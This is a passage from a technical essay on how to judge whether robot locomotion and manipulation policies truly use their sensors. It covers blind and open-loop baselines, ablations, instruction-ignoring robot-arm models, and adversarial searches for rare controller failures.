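| Cartwheel | 100 | 92 | 100 | 43 |
| Running | 100 | 82 | 60 | 30 |

Running up the steepest stairs succeeded in only 30% of trials. This figure is rough because there were only 30 trials, but any reasonable margin of error leaves it far below 94%. Running accounts for 59 of the 99 failures in the whole test but only a fifth of the trials.

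The 94.0% average gives every combination equal weight, though few users would. The robot can be expected to succeed almost every time when walking over boxes and up stairs, but when running up stairs it succeeded 87%, 73% and 30% of the time for risers of 5, 10 and 15 cm, or 63% overall. Readers can see this difference because Wang and colleagues publish the result for every combination and describe the running failures themselves. They could not work it out from the average alone.

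All 11 terrains were within the training range, so the weak results on tall stairs are not failures of extrapolation. It's less clear whether they show a physical limit. The robot walks up these stairs every time, but running demands more of its body. It also has little freedom to slow down, because the method for producing training examples moves the footfalls to suit the terrain but keeps the original timing of the movement. Cassie's fixed speed command raised a similar doubt. Training a specialist only to run up 15 cm stairs, with and without permission to slow down, would help to separate a physical limit from the effect of fixed timing.

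The policy trained on slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the steepest slope in the test was 13.5 degrees. The 94.0% therefore does not measure how the policy performs on the steeper half of that range, or on slopes beyond it.

### Timing a jump

On all these terrains, it's hard to know exactly what a well-adjusted approach would look like. *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) avoids this problem by using a simple video game in which only one approach works. A grey rectangle moves towards a white obstacle, and the agent can either move one pixel to the right or jump. Every jump follows the same path and clears the obstacle only if it starts at one exact distance. Jumping one pixel too early or too late causes a crash.

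The agent earns one point for every pixel it moves to the right, up to 57. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 1,271 versions of the task by varying the position of the obstacle and the height of the floor. They trained an agent on six of them. It solved all six, but only 36 of the other 1,265, or 2.8%.

An agent can get a perfect score on the six training tasks in two ways. It can learn how far from the obstacle to jump, or it can recognise each task from the obstacle's position and memorise the spot on the screen where it has to jump. Both methods earn 57 points every time in training, but only the first works when the obstacle is in a new position.

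Tachet des Combes and colleagues then placed the game at random positions within a larger black screen during training, which made absolute positions useless. The agent now solved up to 1,263 of the 1,265 new tasks, or 99.8%. It could also jump over two obstacles in a row, although it had never seen two in training. To get this large improvement, the researchers had to know in advance which feature mattered and design the training around it. They also tried two methods that were more general, but neither did better than ordinary training.

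Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a method that depended less on such knowledge. They used 286 versions of the game, 18 for training and 268 for testing. They began with the best solution to each training task and calculated how similar two moments from different tasks were. In a game with no randomness, their measure is

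$$d(x, y) = D(x, y) + \gamma\, d(x', y')$$

where D compares the best action at moment x with the best action at moment y, x′ and y′ are the moments that follow, and γ is a factor below 1 that gives later differences less weight. Two moments count as similar if the right thing to do is the same now and afterwards. In this game, that happens when the agent is the same distance from the obstacle in both. Agarwal and colleagues trained the network to represent similar moments in similar ways.

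The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over 100 training runs. "Image changes" means random alterations to the screen's appearance during training.

| Training method | Obstacles between the training positions | Obstacles beyond them | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Similarity method alone | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Image changes alone | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
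| Both | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The best method solved 87.0% of the tasks when the test positions lay between the training positions, but 52.4% when they lay beyond them. Beyond them, it succeeded only close to training positions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' poor ability to extrapolate. The comparison slightly favours the positions in between, because they chose the method's settings using tasks of that type. Even so, researchers who report success on "unseen" obstacles should state whether those obstacles lay inside or outside the training range.

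They also tried measuring similarity by reward instead of by action, counting two moments as similar if the rewards that followed were similar. With everything else the same, the share of tasks solved when the obstacle stood between the training positions fell from 87.0% to 23.1%. Future rewards depend on how far along the course the obstacle stands, which doesn't affect when to jump.

Most walking robots are less prone to this problem. Cassie's grid of terrain heights moves with the robot, so its input includes the distance to an obstacle from the start, and there is no screen position to memorise. A policy with memory could still learn to jump after a certain number of steps if every run began at the same distance from the hurdle. Crowley and colleagues prevented this by varying the starting distance.

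### How to read a curve of success against size

An engineer can plot success rate against obstacle size and mark the sizes that the robot met in training. If success always falls as obstacles get bigger, the engineer can report the point where the curve drops as the robot's limit. Rudin and colleagues summarised their four-legged robots this way, by the hardest terrain that each could cross in 95% of attempts. It would be badly wrong to say that Tidd's biped "crosses gaps of up to 100 cm", because its success rate doesn't fall steadily as gaps get wider.

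A single average can also mislead, because it depends on which gap widths the test includes. Tidd's policy could have averaged anywhere from 11.5% to 72.3% of the course. An equal mix of the four settings gives 36%, which doesn't describe any of them well.

A curve that stays high over the whole training range is what a user of the robot wants, but it may not show that the robot adapts. On hurdles, the high-stepping robot described earlier would also produce a high, flat curve. On other obstacles, the robot loses reward for doing too much as well as too little, so a fixed approach produces a curve with a narrow peak.

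Suppose a robot has to cross five stepping stones in a straight line, and its foot can land up to 5 cm from the centre of each. If its step is 1 cm longer than the spacing, it will be 1 cm off at the first stone and 5 cm off at the fifth. A fixed step of 50 cm therefore works only for spacings from 49 to 51 cm. If a robot reliably crosses rows with spacings from 40 to 60 cm, its success curve rules out a single fixed gait, which no success curve for hurdles could do. The curve doesn't prove that the robot plans ahead, because it might be correcting each step after feeling the edge of the previous stone.

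For hurdles and gaps, the engineer needs a second curve that plots some feature of the approach, such as the position of the last footfall or the foot clearance, against the same obstacle sizes. Interpreting Cassie's results on gaps required both curves.

Plotting a specialist's curve on the same axes helps to explain why the original policy's curve drops. If both curves drop at the same obstacle size, the robot's body may have reached its physical limit. If the specialist still performs well beyond that size, the original policy could have learned more. A drop at the exact edge of the training range, well before the specialist's, suggests that the policy learned to handle only the sizes it was trained on.

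The sizes also need to be close enough together to reveal a drop in the score between them. If Tidd had tested only the easiest and final levels, the gap policy would have scored 45.3 and 72.3. A straight line between those scores would have predicted about 66 for an 80 cm gap, where the policy actually scored 15.4. Even with four settings, the results do not show where between 10 and 80 cm the score starts to fall, or whether the policy could cross a 95 cm gap.

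## Comparison with controllers that cannot see the obstacles

An engineer can compare the specialist's curve with the success curve of a blind controller, which gets no information about the terrain ahead. If the blind controller crosses the same obstacles just as often, the sighted robot's success is no evidence that it used that information.

### What a blind controller's score can show

The same reasoning applies to reward. In the worked example, a robot that stepped high all the way could match the adapting robot's average reward. A blind controller could step high all the way, so that average is not evidence that a robot looks ahead.

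If even one blind controller, whatever its design, matches the score of a controller that can see, it proves that the score is achievable without seeing. If the blind controller scores lower, the evidence that seeing is necessary is weaker, because its training may have gone badly or its network may have been unsuitable, and a better blind controller might close the gap. Engineers should therefore put real effort into the blind version, though they have little incentive to do so when they are presenting a new way of using cameras.

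A sighted controller that clearly beats good blind ones must be benefiting from the terrain information. But it might use that information only to tell stairs from flat ground and switch between two fixed gaits, without fitting its steps to each obstacle.

### Replaying a memorised game

The most extreme comparison is with an open-loop controller, which uses no sensor readings. A well-known early example comes from Atari games. In the original version of the standard software for training agents on these games, each game began in the same state, and the same button presses always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this. It records the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

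Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN, a learning algorithm that chooses actions from the screen image. They then added "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | Brute, original game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
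| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but lost on Freeway and the other two games in the comparison. An earlier study, using a different testing procedure, found that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The Brute performed far worse with sticky actions. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, about 0.3%.

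Memorising can even be the better strategy when nothing varies. Machado and colleagues reproduce a 2015 comparison by Hausknecht and Stone, in which an agent trained with some randomness did worse than a memorising agent in the unchanged games, but better once the games included mild randomness. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns sticky actions on by default to discourage memorising.

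A walking robot could pass a test in the same way if every run used the same course and starting position. DeepMind's 2017 courses were randomly generated, which ruled this out. But sticky actions would not show whether a robot can see, because a blind robot that reacts to what its feet touch can also recover from a mistimed step.

### Walking without sensors

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a fixed motion gets in simulated walking. Their controller swings each joint back and forth. The target angle of joint i at time t is

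$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

where $a_i$ sets the size of the swing, $b_i$ its midpoint, and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another the rest of the time. A leg can therefore move forward quickly and push back slowly. All the joints share the same two speeds. Nothing in the equations depends on a sensor, so a computer could work out the whole motion before the robot starts. A simple motor controller still uses the measured joint angles to turn the targets into torques, but it has no influence on which motion the robot makes.

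This kind of controller needs about a dozen adjustable numbers, while PPO's networks have roughly 800 times as many. The code that Raffin and colleagues published for a simulated swimmer sets only two, a frequency of 0.62 cycles per second and a phase shift of 0.95 of a cycle between its two joints. They found good values with a search algorithm that compares the returns of whole episodes. On one task, the search took two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC, a standard learning algorithm, took 80.

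The team compared the oscillators with SAC and PPO on five standard tasks, all on flat ground. Each method was trained for one million steps, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer (no legs) | 240 | 334 | 356 |
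| Walker2D (two legs, moves in a plane) | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 |

Overall, the oscillators did about as well as PPO and clearly worse than SAC, which they beat only on Swimmer. PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2D are identical, including the margins of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

Matching PPO is easier here than it sounds. The standard reward for Ant includes a point for every step on which the robot has not fallen over, up to 1,000 per episode, so PPO's 796 is less than the robot could have earned by standing still. One million steps is also very little practice. At 50 steps per second, it amounts to less than six hours, whereas training a walking robot normally takes thousands of hours.

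Even so, a respectable score on these tasks is no evidence that a policy uses its sensors, let alone that it would respond to an obstacle. SAC's much higher scores are better evidence that it uses its sensors, but they are not proof, because one sine wave per joint is a very restricted motion and a more elaborate fixed motion might score higher.

Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC and the oscillators to make a cat-sized four-legged robot with springs in its joints move as fast as possible. In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the physical robot, SAC reached only 0.04 and the oscillators 0.36, because SAC's policy had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator. The team deliberately did not vary the simulator's physics during training, as engineers normally do to prepare a policy for a real robot, so this is weak evidence about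 reinforcement learning in general. It does show that the gait with the higher score in simulation barely worked on the physical robot.

### Depending on a sensor without needing it

A policy can fail when a sensor fails even if that sensor provided nothing useful, as another experiment by Raffin and colleagues shows. When they added random noise to a single entry in the list of sensor readings, SAC's performance fell rapidly. The noise did not affect the oscillators, which have no sensors, though random pushes did reduce their scores.

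The team then trained SAC again with noise on that reading from the start. The new policy learned to ignore the reading and performed well despite the noise. The original policy had therefore depended heavily on a reading it did not need.

The same could happen with terrain heights. During training, a network might combine them with its other inputs in an arbitrary way that is harmless as long as the readings look normal. If an engineer disturbed the readings, the robot would fall, even if it had never used them to prepare for a hurdle.

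### Climbing stairs by feel

A blind controller has far more information than an open-loop one, because it can sense the ground by touch. In *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Siekmann, Green and colleagues trained the robot Cassie on random staircases with steps 10 to 21 cm high, keeping the reward they had used for flat ground. On a real outdoor staircase, one of the trained policies, picked at random, succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts going up and 10 of 10 going down. The same results from a robot with cameras would therefore not show that it used them.

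The recorded movements explain much of this success. The stair policy lifts its feet much higher than a policy trained on flat ground and brings them down more steeply. The foot moves forward only 14 cm while it is low enough to hit the front of a step. Cassie does this with every stride, even on flat ground, so it is a real example of the high-stepping robot described earlier.

The cost shows up in energy. Siekmann and colleagues measured the cost of transport,

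$$\text{CoT} = \frac{E}{Mgd}$$

where E is the energy used by the motors, M the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the distance. On flat ground in simulation, the stair policies had an average cost of 0.46 and the flat-ground policies 0.38, so being ready for stairs took about 21% more energy.

They also trained policies with an extra yes-or-no input indicating whether there were stairs within a metre. On flat ground, the cost was 0.39 with the input set to "no" and 0.47 with it set to "yes". These policies prepare for stairs before touching them and would use less energy than a fully blind policy, but they can't tell a 10 cm step from a 21 cm one in advance. A sighted robot that uses less energy than a blind one might likewise be detecting only whether stairs are near.

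In simulation, the blind policies failed much more often on slatted stairs, apparently because they need a solid front face to bump against. Networks without memory could not learn an effective strategy, even though they trained on the same stairs as the networks with memory.

Memory complicates the comparison between blind and sighted robots. After touching one or two steps, a blind robot can use its memory of them to lift its foot in time for a similar one. *SleepWalking* gives some evidence that blind policies can store such information. During training, its robots' networks also had to reconstruct physical quantities, including some about the terrain, from their memory of past movements. Simple linear tests could recover this information from the last layer before the motor commands, so it was available to the policy, though the tests don't show that the policy used it. Because a blind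 robot may remember earlier obstacles, the approach to the first obstacle in a row of similar ones is the best place to look for evidence that a robot is using vision.

Stairs are also unusually easy for a robot to handle without seeing them. *CAP* (2026) tests a simulated humanoid that switches to blind walking when its depth images become unreliable. The table gives its success rates with clean and heavily corrupted images.

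| Obstacle | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 94.4% | 80.6% |
| Platform | 96.1% | 0% |
| Gap | 91.0% | 0% |
| Hurdle | 92.7% | 0% |

The robot could mostly manage stairs by feel, but at a gap its foot touches nothing until it is too late. The zeros are results for this particular blind controller, and one trained on low hurdles might well get over some by stepping high. Comparing them with the results for *CAP*'s own policy also shows that corrupting a robot's images is different from blinding it. That policy, which learned to reconstruct clean images from damaged ones, averaged 97.9% over the four obstacles with the same level of corruption.

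### Blind and sighted versions of the same robot

A more controlled comparison trains blind and sighted policies on the same terrain. *No More Blind Spots* (Gadde, Dugar and colleagues, 2025) did this with Cassie in simulation. One sighted policy received exact terrain heights, and another learned to imitate it using four depth cameras. One blind policy trained on the same mix of terrains as the sighted ones, and another trained only on fairly flat ground. The team ran each policy for 100 episodes on a mixture of easy terrain and 100 on each of three hard terrains: ridges of 50 to 60 cm, stairs with steps of 20 to 30 cm, and blocks of 30 to 50 cm.

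The policy with exact heights succeeded in over 85% of episodes even on the hardest terrain, and the camera policy did nearly as well. Both blind policies did worse, most noticeably on the hard stairs and blocks. On the blocks, up to 60% of a blind policy's episodes ended after a collision of the foot or lower leg, while for the sighted policies the figure was below 20% on every terrain. The sighted policies also coped with the hard stairs, which were higher than any in training.

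The blind policy trained on mixed terrain used the most energy on every terrain, with a peak above 35 kilojoules per episode, because it had settled on exaggeratedly high steps. It used the most even though an episode stops using energy when the robot falls. The sighted policies used less, which suggests that they took high steps only where they needed them.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the sighted policies started from a controller that could already walk, while the blind one trained from scratch. Gadde and colleagues found that this head start sped up the sighted training considerably, so some of the blind policy's disadvantage may come from how it was trained rather than its blindness. A trial also counted as a success if the robot lasted ten seconds without falling, even if it covered little ground.

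Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, isolated the effect of terrain information more cleanly. They trained policies for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with a reward for following speed commands and a penalty for mechanical power. The blind version was identical except that it had no terrain map. Training moved each robot to harder or easier ground depending on how far it got, and its final level measures its ability. Over 12 training runs, the sighted policies reached an average level of 3.11 and the blind ones 1.4.

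The blind policy also developed an odd habit of keeping one front leg stretched out ahead of its body to feel for obstacles before the rest of the body reached them. A robot can therefore change its gait in front of an obstacle without a camera.

The power penalty might have led the blind robot to lift its feet less, so Kordos and colleagues also trained a blind version without the penalty. That version reached only 1.36. A more serious objection is that their networks had no memory beyond the previous action. Siekmann and colleagues found that memory was essential for climbing stairs blind, so the difference between 3.11 and 1.4 probably overstates how much a terrain map adds to a well-designed blind controller. Kordos and colleagues' conclusion that body sensing is not a viable substitute for terrain sensing is too strong for the same reason.

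Measurements of foot height are better evidence of adaptation than reward scores. The sighted policy lifted its feet an average of 2.28 cm on flat ground and 5.72 cm on uneven ground. This difference rules out one fixed gait, but averages over whole terrains don't establish that each step fitted the obstacle under it.

A different policy reached the highest terrain level, 3.72. It had the terrain map but no power penalty, and it lifted its feet high everywhere, using about four times as much energy on flat ground. Without the power penalty, the reward did little to discourage this. Ranking the policies by terrain level would therefore have favored one that adjusted less to the terrain.

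### Removing an input after training

Kordos and colleagues trained a new policy without terrain information. A much quicker method is to blank out an existing policy's terrain readings during the test. Researchers sometimes call both methods ablation, but their results mean different things.

| Method | If the score stays the same | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out the readings of a trained policy | This policy didn't need them on this course | This policy depended on them, perhaps only because blank readings were unfamiliar |
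| Train a new policy without the readings | A robot can do equally well on this course without them | They were useful, or the new policy's training or design was poor |

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the Go2 robot that can fall back on body sensing. In the first stage of training, a policy receives a terrain map, which the program randomly switches off so that the policy also learns to walk without it. A second policy, which uses a camera, then learns to imitate the first. It estimates how uncertain its view of the terrain is, and a gate cuts off the visual information when the images look unreliable.

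Wang and colleagues tested this design and two simpler versions in simulation with badly corrupted images. The table gives the percentage of 100 episodes in which the robot crossed the terrain.

| Terrain | No switching-off in training | Switching-off but no gate | *PROOF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Uphill | 0 | 79 | 99 |
| Downhill | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Upstairs | 0 | 73 | 95 |
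| Downstairs | 0 | 91 | 100 |

The policy that always had a working terrain map during training failed every time, even on rough flat ground. Its failures don't mean that vision is essential on these terrains, because the other columns show that the robot can cross all five with little or no usable vision if it has practised doing so. Wang and colleagues left gaps, beams and high platforms out of this test because a robot cannot prepare for them without seeing them.

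On the upward stairs, the reward for following the commanded speed averaged 0.69 without the gate and 0.72 with it. The success rates were 73% and 95%, so the reward hardly reflected a difference that would matter a great deal in practice.

Retraining a controller without obstacle information takes longer, but it directly tests whether the controller can earn the same score without seeing the obstacles. When Dong and colleagues trained a version of MARG without a terrain map, it often ran straight into the gaps. Such a result still applies only to the conditions tested, as an example from robot arms shows.

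### Robot arms that disregard their instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, such as to pick up a can of soup and put it in a basket. LIBERO is the most widely used set of simulated tasks for testing these models. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of the model OpenVLA-OFT, one without a wrist camera and one with it. Under standard conditions, they succeeded in 95.3% and 97.1% of runs, respectively. When the researchers moved the main camera, the rates fell to 16.8% and 59.7%. The standard scores therefore gave little indication of how much the wrist camera helped when the main camera moved.

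The instruction has attracted more attention than any other input. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions too small to notice. Leading models score over 90% on LIBERO. When the team replaced an instruction to fetch salad dressing with "xxx", the arm fetched the dressing anyway. When they removed the bottle, the arm tried to grasp it where it usually stood. These are illustrations rather than measured rates, and they are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the models are severely sensitive to small changes in wording.

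When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, LIBERO-Object, and significantly worse only on the longest tasks. They then changed the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene. The success rate fell to nearly zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm carried out the original task, for example picking up the soup when told to pick up the butter.

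They conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. Later results suggest that this is too strong. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT kept an average success rate of 69.1% across LIBERO without instructions, and π0.5 kept 51.7%. Both scores are high for robots that haven't been told what to do, but well below the models' normal scores. When the researchers named a different object, π0.5 sometimes reached for that object and sometimes for the one from training.

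The effect also varies greatly between tasks. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when every instruction was replaced with a generic command such as "do something", a version of the model π0 succeeded in 96.2% of runs on LIBERO-Object but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Goal, ten different tasks share one scene, so the image alone doesn't identify the task. In the other LIBERO groups, it often does.

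*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) puts this in mathematical form. Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action is

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

where H measures uncertainty. The right-hand side is how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the image. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, it is zero, and a model that learns by imitating examples can do just as well without reading. With ten equally likely instructions it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

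The same inequality holds for a walking robot if v stands for what it feels and remembers, and ℓ for the terrain ahead. If every hurdle is 20 cm high and 4 metres from the next, a robot with a good memory can predict the next one, and terrain heights give it almost no new information. If the next hurdle could instead have any of four equally likely heights, the terrain heights would add at most 2 bits. The high-stepping robot uses none of this information, so varied hurdles allow adaptation but do not require it.

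*LangForce* (2026) reports the corresponding retraining test for instructions. A model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them. The second score is therefore very weak evidence that the model follows instructions, though it may do so.

Scores on the harder tests have risen quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 91.2% when the instructions are reworded. But rewording doesn't change what the arm has to do, so a model that ignored the instruction would also do well. *RoboSeed* (2026), which measured 83.9% for another model on the same reworded instructions, rightly warns that its results don't show that the model understands language. Changing the goal, as Fei and colleagues did, is a much better test.

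### Giving a robot false terrain readings

Changing the goal works because the new instruction is normal but calls for a different movement. Engineers can change the terrain readings in the same way, as in the simulated cliff for Cassie. Suppose a simulated robot faces a 40 cm hurdle, and the engineer edits the terrain heights it receives to show a 20 cm one. The high-stepping robot clears the hurdle as usual. A robot that fits its step to the readings, leaving about 8 cm of clearance, lifts its foot to 28 cm and hits the hurdle.

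In this test, a collision is evidence that the robot adapts. Readings of 20 cm hurdles appeared many times in training, so the collision is unlikely to be caused by unfamiliar input, as it could be if the engineer had blanked out the readings. To rule out a stumble, the engineer should record how high the robot lifted its foot before contact.

Repeating the test with false heights from 5 to 40 cm would also reveal a robot that only switches between two gaits. Its foot height would jump once, at the reading where it changes gait, and stay level on either side. If the robot adjusts its step to the height of the hurdle, its foot height should rise steadily with the false reading while the actual hurdle stays the same.

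## Searching for the conditions under which a controller fails

An engineer who gives a robot false hurdle heights still has to decide which hurdles to test. The robot might clear hurdles of every height after a flat approach and fall only when a 35 cm hurdle stands just beyond a gap. Few people would think to test that combination, but a program can search for it.

### Why random courses miss rare failures

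If a robot fails on a fraction p of randomly generated courses, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

This chance reaches 95% when N is about 3/p, so a failure that occurs on one course in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs to find. Such a failure also barely affects the reward score, because the average falls by only about 0.01% even if the robot loses its entire return on that course.

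Trained policies can fail this rarely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet from a randomly chosen standing pose. The median of the five policies they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running 3,000 random tests on that policy would probably reveal no falls. A 95% chance of seeing one would require over 300,000 episodes, more than the policy was trained on.

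### How a search works

For a hurdle course, a simple search could go like this:

1. Set the limits, such as hurdles of 10 to 40 cm standing at least 2 metres apart.
2. Generate some courses within those limits and run the policy several times on each.
3. Keep the courses on which it did worst, and change them slightly by raising one hurdle or moving another.
4. Repeat until the robot fails reliably or the time runs out.

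The search needs a measure of how close the robot is to failing. If the robot clears every course except a rare one, a record of successes and failures can't guide the search toward that course. Foot clearance would help, because a course that reduces the margin from 8 cm to 2 cm is closer to causing a trip, even though the robot succeeds both times.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on the humanoid's falls from early in training, when it fell often, to predict how risky each starting pose was. They then drew many poses at random and ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The method assumes that a policy fails in ways related to its weaker predecessors' failures, though not necessarily from the same poses. Replaying the poses that had caused falls in training took about 10,000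 episodes to find a fall in the median case, and for one policy it found none.

A long search tends to overstate how often a controller fails on the worst course it finds. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of completing each of 1,000 courses, and an engineer runs it ten times on each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one course will show five or more failures by luck. The engineer should rerun the worst courses and report only the new runs.

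### Simple mazes that defeated good agents

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigate computer-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. The agents' average performance had reached human level. The researchers then searched for failures by optimising the structure of the mazes to make the agents do badly. They found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal.

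Like Tidd's biped on the narrower gaps, the agents failed an easier test, which suggests that they had not simply reached the limit of their ability.

The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures, so a quirk of one network is an unlikely cause. A bias in the training mazes, which the researchers set out to look for, seems more plausible to me than coincidence.

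 It also makes the failures reusable, since courses that tripped one walking policy would be a cheap first test for the next.

### Small disturbances that bring down a robust robot

A search can also vary what happens to the robot during a run. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an "attack policy" to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, fall over. At every time step, the policy received the same observations as the robot's controller and chose a disturbance. It lost a point for each step before the robot failed, and gained reward for tilting or shaking the body and for overloading the motors. The training also favoured smooth disturbances, because otherwise the policy flipped between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

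They began with a simple blind controller walking on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The attack policy could push the body with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and 100 sideways. Four standard tests with random pushes of similar strength caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the attack policy succeeded every time. The random tests correctly showed that random pushes of this size rarely or never topple the robot, but they could not show how the robot would respond to a well-timed series of pushes.

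The harder target was a terrain-sensing controller used in the winning entry to the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore underground.

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| Change to the commanded velocity | 0.5 m/s in each direction, 0.5 rad/s of turning |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° on each axis |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds. No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the physical robot, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° but not with errors of up to 2°.

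They then retrained the controller, replacing the random disturbances with the attack policy in 5% of cases. After this, a newly trained attack policy could not topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The controller's accuracy in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second on the four terrains tested. But one round of retraining isn't always enough. In another experiment, a robot whose controller had learned to withstand pushes to the left still fell when a new attack policy pushed it to the right.

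An engineer who searches for the lowest reward could miss a controller's most serious failures. When Shi and colleagues trained an attack policy only to minimise the controller's reward, the robot followed its commands badly and strained its motors, but it didn't fall. A fall brought a reward of 0, whereas walking badly kept bringing penalties.

None of these attacks altered the terrain heights that the controller received, so they show little about how it used them. But adding false heights to the search would make the high-stepping robot look more robust than one that adapts, because false heights trip only the robot that adapts.

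### Building new terrain from failures

*FCTS* (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to decide what a four-legged robot should practise next. The robot can already do some parkour, and the aim is to prepare it for places such as construction and disaster sites. The method runs the current policy 512 times on a fixed set of test terrains and finds the point where the robot most often stops. It records the cause of the failure, the robot's orientation, a map of the surrounding 8 by 8 metres and images.

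A large language model uses this record to write three new terrains. One reproduces the failure, another varies its geometry, and the third combines the two. The policy spends half its further training on these and half on terrains from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't lose old skills. Since each round is a full training run, the program keeps every saved policy in a tree and favours branches that have improved most, while still trying neglected ones. It completes about 25 rounds in 24 hours.

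The researchers compared FCTS with Extreme Parkour, which uses hand-designed terrains, and Eurekaverse, in which a language model revises the terrains according to the policy's overall performance. They also gave one version of Eurekaverse the same descriptions of the test terrains that FCTS had. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed routes through two sites reconstructed from scans. None of these scores come from policies trained on those sites.

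| Route | Extreme Parkour | Eurekaverse | Eurekaverse with descriptions | FCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 29.8 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| Debris, medium | 23.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 85.8 |
| Debris, hard | 11.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 44.7 |
| Debris, very hard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Exposed beams, medium | 0.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 10.2 |
| Exposed beams, hard | 10.9 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 27.7 |

FCTS has a very large advantage on the debris site. On the exposed beams, its advantage is small on one route, and it performs worse than ordinary Eurekaverse on the other.

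Parameswaran and colleagues choose, from all the policies in the tree, the one that does best on the target site, so the sites were not entirely unseen. This is a reasonable way to prepare for an already scanned site, but it makes the method appear to generalise better than it does. The selection probably can't account for a rise from 28.4% to 85.8%, though it could easily account for the 4-point lead on the hard beam route.

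It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing where the robot failed, because FCTS also differs from Eurekaverse in its tree search and its rehearsal of old terrains. Running the same tree search with only an overall score as feedback would separate these effects.

The method works on the most common failure and could therefore not address a fall that happens once in 100,000 runs, so it is better suited to improving a policy that fails often than to certifying one that rarely fails.

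### Can a search make any controller fail?

Finding one fall is weak evidence against a policy unless the engineer also reports what it took to cause it, because a determined search may find failures in anything. People who can walk still trip when one stair is slightly higher than the rest. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated robot whose controller used a model of the robot's physics instead of a trained network.

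Limiting the search to plausible conditions answers part of the objection. ANYmal's real orientation errors reached almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor, so the size of the attacks was realistic. Their timing was less realistic, because the attack policy responded to the robot's movements at every step and ordinary sensor errors don't. Uesato and colleagues set a stricter limit by using only starting poses that could have come up in ordinary testing, so any fall they found would eventually have occurred without the search.

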